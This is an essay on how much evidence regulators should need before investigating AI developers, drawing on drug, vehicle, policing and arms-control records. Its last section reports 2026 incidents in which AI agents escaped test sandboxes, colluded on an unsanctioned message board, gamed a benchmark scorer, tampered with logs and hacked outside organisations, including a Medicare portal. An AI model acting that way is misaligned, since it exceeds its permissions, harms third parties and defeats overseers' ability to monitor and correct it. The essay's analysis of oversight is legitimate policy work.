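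Because the law required the FTC to explain its demand, the judges could treat its failure to do so as a sign of bad faith. The FTC said that 16 others had also received demands, but it had not shown that those demands were as broad. An agency that had sent everyone the same list could easily have shown this. Neither explaining a demand nor sending everyone the same list requires evidence of danger, so an authority could do both and still investigate early.

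Even so, an agency can withdraw a demand just before it loses, after its target has spent a year paying lawyers. It can also try another approach after losing. Techdirt, a technology blog fiercely critical of Ferguson, reports that in June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a court found the agency's investigation of the group unconstitutional. For an intrusive step such as taking a company's model weights, requiring independent approval beforehand would be safer.

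### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The remaining argument is that governments should respond to harm that has happened, or has at least been demonstrated, rather than to predictions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view most fully. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been millions of them, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. AI risk has no such record and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The paper also argues that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on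 the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

Like the scholars Marchant and Stevens, they think precaution suits AI badly because a product's risks are hard to identify before people use it. They would put more effort into resilience, which means helping society cope with harm from any source. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully, and hospitals could get help securing their computers.

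The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, argues that a government intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts something before harm has appeared, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It notes that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. It also cites the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a current example of worrying state control.

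This is an argument against restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly support gathering information. They recommend "evidence-seeking policies" and favour transparency requirements, compulsory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection. They also accept auditing and regard voluntary government testing before release as fairly mild. The encryption case suggests a limit, however, because an investigation meant to frighten someone out of releasing software is in practice a restriction.

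Their doubts about probability are also a weaker objection to testing. Officials can find out whether a model writes working attacks on hospital software without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Resilience depends on such findings. If a hospital needs three months to fix its systems, somebody has to discover a new kind of attack at least three months before criminals can use it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several other, briefer demands for evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart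 from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks", meaning the danger AI adds to that of ordinary computers. A group of 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy".

Most of them were objecting to new restrictions. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The 17 researchers also called for model evaluations and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about either. Casado's position is the hardest to reconcile with an investigation, because new powers to inspect AI companies would themselves depart from existing rules.

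### Is the available evidence a fair sample?

Casper and his co-authors value evidence as much as their opponents do, but they object to requiring it before acting, partly because the evidence that reaches the public is a skewed sample. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

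A clean record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth flight, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The paper also compares calls for evidence-based AI policy to tobacco and fossil fuel companies' use of calls for more research to delay regulation, and it complains that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to industry. That is a reason to read the researchers' article carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and the merits of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument don't depend on who makes it.

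The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register a model or report an incident. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific knowledge can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing knowledge and cost little.

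A compelled evaluation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It doesn't restrict what a developer may do, so it belongs with the process rules. But the authors defend process rules largely because the burden is light, and in their example the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Handing over the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is a much larger burden. Their argument therefore strongly supports information requests and duties that apply to every developer, but deep access to a particular model needs further justification.

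The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of scientists wrote for governments, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, the harm may happen first. How long they can afford to wait depends on how fast AI improves. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then advance very quickly. If that is right, the first demonstrated harm could be too large to learn from. This disagreement matters much more for bans than for investigations, since people on both sides want better information.

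### Evidence that only an investigation can supply

A high threshold is open to the objection that it is circular, because it requires proof of danger before the test that could provide it. Supporters can reply that this is exaggerated, because evidence can come from other sources. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, employees can disclose what they know, and accidents leave evidence. CCIA Europe's sequence of documents first and model access later is also designed to build up evidence at each step.

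The reply is strongest for a model that has already been released, since outsiders cannot test one that its developer uses only internally. Even for a released model, tests through the public interface mostly show how well the safeguards work. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the testers have learned little about what it could do for a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. To find that out, they would need access to a version without the safeguards.

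A rough calculation shows how many dangerous models officials could miss by setting a high threshold. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous and officials have two cheap ways to look for them. Reading a developer's documents flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, while testing through the public interface flags 50% and 5%, respectively. Suppose also that the two methods' errors are independent.

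| Warnings | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Documents only | 14% |
| Public interface only | 19% |
| Both | 76% |

If officials must show that a model is probably dangerous before they examine it more deeply, only models with both warnings qualify. About two of the 100 models do, including an average of 1.5 of the five dangerous ones. Most of the models officials examined would be dangerous, but they would miss 70% of the dangerous models on average.

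With a threshold of 10%, a single warning would be enough for officials to examine a model. They would examine about 18 models, including four of the five dangerous ones. The 16 extra evaluations would cost about $320 million at $20 million each. If each evaluation of a dangerous model averted 30% of a $1 billion loss, as in the earlier example, the extra evaluations would avert about $750 million in losses. If the loss were only $100 million, the extra evaluations would cost more than they saved.

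The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. When the early evidence is weak, requiring strong evidence excludes most dangerous models as well as most harmless ones. The circularity is therefore only partial, and it is worst for deep access, where officials have the fewest other ways to learn what they need.

### When a report brings the inspectors

A low threshold can discourage developers from reporting bad test results, as well as from running the tests.

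Suppose an investigation would cost the developer $15 million in staff time and delay, and officials would have a 10% chance of discovering a result it had hidden. The fine for hiding it would have to exceed $150 million before silence became the more expensive choice on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small if reports made under its law led to such investigations. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with $20 billion in sales, which could face a fine of $600 million. Companies also care about their reputations and keeping their staff, so some would report anyway.

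A developer can avoid the dilemma by never writing the result down. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary legal advice already encourages this. They quote guidance warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, the email may later help someone who sues. They propose requiring developers to document their risk assessments and letting courts compare each company's records with those of its competitors. A company with suspiciously thin records would then look worse than one that had written down its problems.

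A high threshold would also encourage developers to report bad results, since a single one would rarely lead to an inspection. But reports do little good if the authority seldom acts on them. A better approach is to make reporting less burdensome for developers while still letting officials use what they learn.

American aviation encourages pilots to report their own mistakes. They can do so through a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it promptly. An AI authority could similarly promise not to fine a developer for a problem that the developer reported within, say, ten days. The authority should still be free to investigate or restrict the model, which may be dangerous even if the developer has been honest. The promise should exclude developers that knowingly broke the rules, because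 they could otherwise avoid a fine by reporting themselves just before they expected to be caught.

A developer protected from fines would still bear the burden of the investigation itself. The authority could reduce that burden by starting with the developer's own account and limiting any tests to the reported problem. Questioning every other frontier developer about the same problem would also help.

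Whistleblowers would also help, because they make hidden results more likely to come out. If protecting them raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, the fine needed to deter silence would fall from $150 million to $37.5 million.

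## False alarms and missed warnings in other regulated fields

People who want strong evidence before an investigation opens expect most early investigations to be false alarms, while their opponents expect that officials who wait for such evidence will act too late and miss real dangers. No authority has investigated enough AI models to show who is right, but regulators of food, drugs, cars and companies have made both mistakes for decades, and researchers have tried to count them.

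### Four false alarms out of 88

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a literature search for cases in which critics accused regulators of overreacting. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists 88 such cases and classifies only four of them as false alarms.

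| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk might have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

A case counted as a false alarm only if officials had imposed some measure and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. The authors judged each case themselves, relying first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, was much more critical, arguing that the authors called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions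 as true values.

Even if Cox is wrong, the 32 unsettled cases are a problem. Together with the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, they make 64 cases. False alarms would account for 6% of these if all the unsettled risks turned out to be real, and 56% if none did. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their data fit almost any answer. They also don't treat a decision to study a risk further as regulation, so their count would leave out an investigation that found nothing, however much it cost.

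In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

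The alarm was false, but the decision to vaccinate was not obviously a bad one. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a similar loss, the cost formula would have justified the programme at a 7% chance of a pandemic, ignoring side effects. A better criticism is that officials hardly considered the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. One adviser suggested this, but others dismissed the idea because distribution would take too long. An AI authority will often have a similar intermediate option, such as testing a model and drafting a withdrawal order without yet issuing it.

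Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was another of the four. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on it because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not cause the disease in people, but the labels stayed until 2000. Nobody could have known in 1977 that rats would be a poor guide to the effect on people. Officials who rely on tests of AI models in simulated conditions could make the same mistake, and might also take years to find out.

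### Warnings about drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of side effects and publishes a list of possible dangers it finds in them. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed the 603 possible dangers listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and it had taken action on 322 (78%) of those resolved. Nearly all of these actions included a change to the drug's label.

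The FDA's decision to act on a warning does not prove that the warning was right, so this record may be less impressive than it seems for a system based on reports that anyone can send in. The researchers looked for independent support for warnings from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published research on 57 resolved warnings, and at least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which monitors drug safety using health data, had assessed four of the warnings, and none of its assessments supported the action.

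The other 40 warnings were not necessarily false alarms. The researchers did not accept reports of individual cases as support, and 70% of the publications they found were such reports (Schneider, 2022, *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*). A very rare side effect may never get a larger study. FDA staff also see trial data and foreign regulators' decisions that the public does not. There is no universally accepted way to tell a real drug risk from a false signal, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, so even a well-funded study might not settle the matter.

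The success rate also depends on whether counting starts before or after the first review, because FDA staff had already sifted the reports before listing a warning. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* describes a pilot project that found about 500 statistical signals in the records of British family doctors. Reviewers closed more than 400 of them at the first check. An AI authority should publish its false-alarm rate both for all raw alerts and for only those that survived a first review, because it could make the rate look high or low by choosing which alerts to count.

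The FDA can add a line to a drug's label on thin evidence because the change takes little effort and is easy to revise. Withdrawing a drug would require stronger evidence. The closest AI equivalent to a label change is probably a request that a developer strengthen one safeguard.

### Police stops in New York

New York police made 4.4 million stops under the reasonable suspicion standard between January 2004 and June 2012. A federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, examined the police department's figures for these stops in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013). Six per cent of the stops ended in an arrest and another 6% in a summons. Officers frisked about half of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks.

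The federal judges in McCauliff's survey put reasonable suspicion at about 30% certainty. Officers are supposed to have reasonable suspicion that a person is armed before frisking them, so by the judges' standard at least 30% of frisks should have turned up a weapon. The actual share was about 1.5%.

One reason is that many officers did not follow the standard. They had to record their reasons on a form, but they could tick vague boxes such as "furtive movements". The share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the Constitution. Written reasons protect people only if somebody compares them with what the search found. That is hard to do for 4.4 million stops, but an authority that opens a dozen cases a year could do it easily.

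The number of recorded stops later fell from about 686,000 in 2011 to about 12,000 in 2016, and murders also fell over those years. Officers may have left some stops off the record, and many other things affect the murder rate. Still, the city seems to have avoided hundreds of thousands of false alarms a year with no obvious loss of safety. This is the best evidence here for critics of investigations that are easy to start. A low threshold can produce huge numbers of useless searches, and the people who order them may not notice how little the searches find.

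A street stop also affects one person for a few minutes, while an investigation of an AI company costs far more. On the other hand, the worst thing an officer is likely to miss is a gun, and missing a dangerous AI model could lead to much greater harm.

### What an investigation does to a company

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, investigates companies in secret, so usually only its staff, the company's senior managers and their outside lawyers know. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2020) uses data on all the investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. There were nearly 13,000, according to the Foster School of Business's *Undisclosed Investigations*, and the companies initially disclosed only 19% of them.

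The companies under investigation later performed worse, which suggests that the SEC had not picked them at random. Later performance is a more informative test than the share of cases that ended in enforcement, because the SEC may drop a case when it cannot prove a real offence. But the investigations may have caused some of the decline, through legal fees and the time managers spent answering questions. Publicity cannot explain most of the decline, since the public did not know about most of the investigations.

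Publicity seems to hurt companies under investigation. Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, studied SEC fraud investigations, including those that ended with no action. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) summarises their analysis of data from 2002 to 2005. It reports that companies that disclosed an investigation saw their share price fall and often fired their chief executive, even when the SEC brought no charges. The study probably overstates the effect of disclosure, because managers chose whether to disclose and those with worse problems may have been more willing to do so.

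An AI authority could reduce the harm from a false alarm by keeping its early inquiries confidential, which would justify a lower threshold for opening them. But insiders can exploit the secrecy. Blackburne and his co-authors found that insider share sales spiked at companies whose investigations later ended badly. Secrecy would also stop other developers from checking their own models for the same fault, unless the authority described the fault to them without naming the company.

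### The ignition switch

In some small General Motors (GM) cars, a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, had received reports of the fault since 2003. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes what the agency knew and what its staff did about it.

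| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys | Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches |
| April 2007 | NHTSA's own crash investigators named the switch as a possible reason for an air bag failure | The defects office did not review their report |
| June 2007 | A state trooper's report on the same fatal crash blamed the switch | Two employees read it and missed the connection |
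| November 2007 | A proposal to investigate air bag failures cited 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes | A panel declined it without recording why |
| February 2010 | New complaints led a screener to reconsider the proposal | He dropped the idea because the rate of complaints was falling |
| May 2011 | One of the models, the Chevrolet Cobalt, ranked fourth of 22 vehicles for fatal incidents involving air bags | No investigation |
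| 2012–2013 | GM sent 13 field reports that may have involved the switch | Staff read one; their software could not process the file format of most of the others |

In 2007 the panel believed that the air bags were not supposed to open because the drivers had not been wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. Staff later told the auditors that this belief came from a misunderstanding of air bags. An investigator had also reported that the cars drew complaints at about the same rate as similar models. A senior official who missed the meeting thought the deaths made it a case to "jump on" quickly. The panel asked for somebody to monitor the problem, but the employee assigned to do it left in 2008 and was not replaced in that role.

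NHTSA had not agreed on a threshold for the evidence to meet. Its lawyers said that a recall required a severe hazard and either frequent failures or a known cause. The head of the division that screened complaints wanted all three before anyone proposed an investigation. His director did not think a known cause was necessary. An employee who knew of four deaths but not their cause could not tell whether that was enough to propose an investigation.

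Asking for the cause before opening an investigation was also circular, since investigations exist largely to find the cause. Screeners tried to do the engineering themselves, and one froze a brake part to see how ice affected it. NHTSA could make manufacturers hand over information before it opened an investigation, but three of the eight senior screeners did not know this.

In 2011 and 2012, about 70% of the office's investigations ended in a recall. Officials preferred cases that were likely to succeed, and one division chief feared that the office would lose credibility with manufacturers if too many failed. But 70% is an average, and the threshold for opening an investigation depends on the weakest case that officials accept. If half of their investigations were certain to succeed and the other half had a 40% chance, the average would be 70%, and they would be rejecting any case below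 40%. That would be a very high threshold for investigating a fault that might kill people.

A lower threshold might not have been enough. The 2007 proposal did not mention the ignition switch, and an investigation by people who misunderstood air bags could have failed too. The auditors also had the advantage of knowing what to look for. By 2014, one employee was spending half his working time initially screening about 330 complaints a day, most of which had nothing to do with GM's switch.

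NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, including those to issue guidance on how much evidence an investigation needs and to record the reasons for each decision. It also said it would send manufacturers a notice when a possible danger was very severe but the evidence was too weak to open an investigation. This notice is similar to the inexpensive information request that the cost calculation supports.

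### An inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, has one of the lowest thresholds for investigation in international law. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and inspectors may arrive as little as 12 hours after that country learns of the request. The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows its Executive Council to stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all the council's members agree within 12 hours that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty.

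Under the treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to block it, whereas Europe's scientific panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert.

Yet by 2020 no government had requested a challenge inspection, and none seems to have done so since. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses arms-control expert Paul Walker's question of why a government with such specific intelligence about the sites had not sent inspectors instead.

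The rules may discourage governments from requesting inspections. A government must explain the basis for its concern, which could reveal how it spies on the other country. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would look innocent, and the council could consider making the accuser pay if it had abused the right. The accuser might also fear an inspection in return. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to sites that governments declared themselves, because those visits don't require an accusation.

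A low threshold is therefore not enough if people would suffer for acting on it. Experts on an AI panel may hope to work for the developers they would be accusing, and a government may not want to annoy an ally whose companies build the models. Staff who routinely open investigations have less to lose, and no one has to risk accusing a developer when investigations follow a fixed schedule.

### Mistakes that nobody can count

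The figures from these fields measure different things, and each leaves out the dangers that officials never examined, so they are a poor basis for ranking the fields by how often officials' suspicions proved right.

| Field | What counts as a success | Share | Missing from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York police stops | Arrest or summons | 12% | Offenders whom officers did not stop |
| US drug warnings | Regulatory action | 78% | Side effects that nobody reported |
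| US vehicle defects | Recall | About 70% | Defects that officials declined to investigate |

A missed danger usually becomes visible only when it does harm. Suppose an authority has overlooked four dangerous AI models, and each has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident in a given year. In about two years out of three there would be no accident, and the authority would appear to have missed nothing. Its investigations, by contrast, would show up in its budget and in developers' complaints about delays. Officials who learn only from what they can see will gradually raise the threshold for investigating until there is a disaster.

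Reviews after a disaster have the opposite bias. Investigators search the files for warnings and nearly always find some, because any large regulator receives thousands. To judge whether NHTSA should have acted in 2007, one would want to know how many other cars with similar records of deaths and complaints turned out to be safe. Nobody audits a regulator for correctly ignoring a complaint, so the GM case shows that officials can miss strong evidence but gives little indication of how often such evidence is misleading.

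False alarms are hard to confirm because if officials withdraw a model, nobody can tell whether they prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened. Even when a product stays on sale, proving it safe can take decades, as it did with saccharin.

An authority can correct some of this by rechecking a random sample of the warnings it dismissed and testing a few models that nobody suspects. If several of the dismissed warnings prove serious, it can lower its threshold for investigating before anyone gets hurt.

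### How much applies to frontier models

NHTSA carried out 1,060 defect investigations in ten years, enough to see whether a change in its threshold made any difference, but an AI authority might carry out only ten. If all ten models proved harmless, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as 26%, since even at that rate ten in a row would be harmless about one time in 20. Models also change faster than cars, so by the time an authority had investigated 100 of them, the early cases might be little help in judging the latest models.

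The small number of models matters less for some dangers than for others. There are few drugs of any one type, but millions of people take them, so rare side effects eventually show up in the reports. A frontier model may have hundreds of millions of users, and an authority could detect bad medical advice or a tendency to delete files in much the same way. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, the authority could not wait for cases to accumulate and would have to rely on tests and near misses, including incidents like those of 2026 in which models escaped their developers' control.

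AI differs from these fields most in whether a mistake can be corrected. GM could still recall its cars eleven years after the first complaint, and the FDA can change a label again if the science changes. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back, and a disaster as large as some people fear might leave nobody able to learn from it. Regulators in other fields have mostly found the right threshold by getting it wrong and adjusting. That method is still reasonable for recoverable AI harms, but for irreversible ones an authority would have to start with a lower threshold than its own record could justify.

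## What set off the inquiries of 2026 and how far such evidence can be trusted

Regulators got their first real cases in the summer of 2026. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them or using them internally. Authorities in Brussels, Washington, California and Canberra opened inquiries. The dates show how much each authority knew before it acted, and nearly all of it came from the developers.

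### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents got out of the isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

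OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and further details came out in stages. Late that month Hugging Face published its own account, with contributions from OpenAI, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, as Fortune (2026) reported. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted on 31 July that OpenAI had found more affected outside organisations than it first reported. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

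From 21 July, any authority had the developer's admission and a victim who could confirm it. That evidence went well beyond reasonable suspicion and made it almost certain that a break-in had happened. It was much less clear how dangerous the models were to anyone else, or whether the next attack would be worse. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They had opened five customer datasets but had not touched other models or applications that customers used.

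### What the Commission knew

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a blog post therefore seems mistaken, though the Commission still learned of the incidents from the developers.

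Both companies also volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa-AFX, reported the requests on 9 October, 88 days after the period that OpenAI's investigators examined.

Uuk notes that by late November the Commission was asking for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. The last question was a good one, because a developer has to notice an escape before it can report one. If monitoring gets worse, the number of reported incidents may fall while the real number rises.

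*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission already had more than enough evidence for "reason to suspect" when its powers took effect on 2 August, so a high evidence threshold does not explain this pace. It spent the next ten weeks on talks, volunteered documents and the general round of letters in August. Harsher steps require stronger evidence. A request for safeguards needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation, and the Commission says it has sent only requests for information. An interim order needs an apparent breach of the law, and lawyers disagree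 about whether there was one.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-ins happened before the models involved went on the EU market, according to Euronews. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a fuller account of the dispute that Euronews uncovered. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test.

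A Commission official, who spoke anonymously, partly agreed, saying that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources offered another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would cover more cases than the official's argument, because a developer can assess risks badly without anything escaping.

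The virus comparison, though appealing, gives officials authority over a test only after it has gone wrong. If an employee had sent the AI Office convincing proof on 6 July that the agents were about to get out, the Act would not yet have been enforceable on the official's reading. The risk-assessment argument avoids this problem, but anyone making it has to explain what the exemption still covers if officials can inspect how a company assesses its research.

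The dispute may not matter much for a letter. In *Oklahoma Press*, the US Supreme Court let an official demand records to find out whether the law applied to a company. European courts don't have to follow that case, but its reasoning fits, since the Commission can't tell without asking whether an escape affected the EU market. The dispute matters far more for a fine, because if Scannell is right, the Commission could collect detailed answers about both incidents and have no power to penalise either company for what happened. Legislators should settle this by letting officials ask about models in testing while keeping those models exempt from most other duties.

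### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided that argument by relying on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Other state attorneys general had demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

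*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is a stronger reason to question the other labs than to leave OpenAI alone.

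The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may define an incident differently. If they use the same definition, the public knew of roughly a third of the incidents, and officials learned of the rest through the investigation.

To win, Bonta will ordinarily need a preponderance of the evidence. He should have little trouble proving the break-in, which OpenAI itself announced. Proving that the company misled people about its safety practices is harder, because that depends on what it promised and what it knew at the time.

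### The Medicare portal

Australia's case was the earliest, but officials learned of it last. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

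| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
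| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

(An Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July. The tabled documents and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, both put it in June.)

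Like the anonymous letter in *Illinois v. Gates*, OpenAI's email arrived without warning and officials had to check it. But the email was a signed confession, and the agency's own staff confirmed the flaw within five days, which is easily enough to justify an investigation. Albanese said an inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Those would be much harder to prove if the offence required intent, because nobody seems to have asked the agent to break in.

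The government described the information as not particularly sensitive, and no personal records were involved. But this small breach may be more worrying evidence about the model than the attack on Hugging Face. The agent in June was doing ordinary research and started hacking when it could not get the data it was looking for, while the agents in July were taking a hacking test. However, the June agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the version that customers use might have behaved better.

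### Did any inquiry come before the harm?

The Federal Trade Commission, which confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, has the best claim to have started before OpenAI's model went rogue. An official said it had, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) says the inquiry opened in the summer. If both reports are right, the FTC probably started in June or early July, which could still have been after the Medicare breach that nobody outside OpenAI knew about.

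Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had concerns about the companies, and that the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. The FTC has not said publicly what those concerns were. It reportedly sent its formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, three months after the attack, and an inquiry is unlikely to prevent much before it compels anyone to answer questions.

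| Authority | What it had to go on | First known compulsory step | What the evidence would have met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Private notice from both developers in July | General letters on 24 August, targeted ones by 9 October | Reasonable suspicion and more; a breach of the AI Act is in dispute |
| California | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | Subpoena on 30 September | Probable cause for the break-in |
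| FTC | Unexplained concerns, then the July attack | Demands on 14 October | Before the attack, nothing known publicly; afterwards, reasonable suspicion |
| Australia | OpenAI's email of 10 September | None reported by 24 September | Probable cause for the break-in, once staff had confirmed the flaw |

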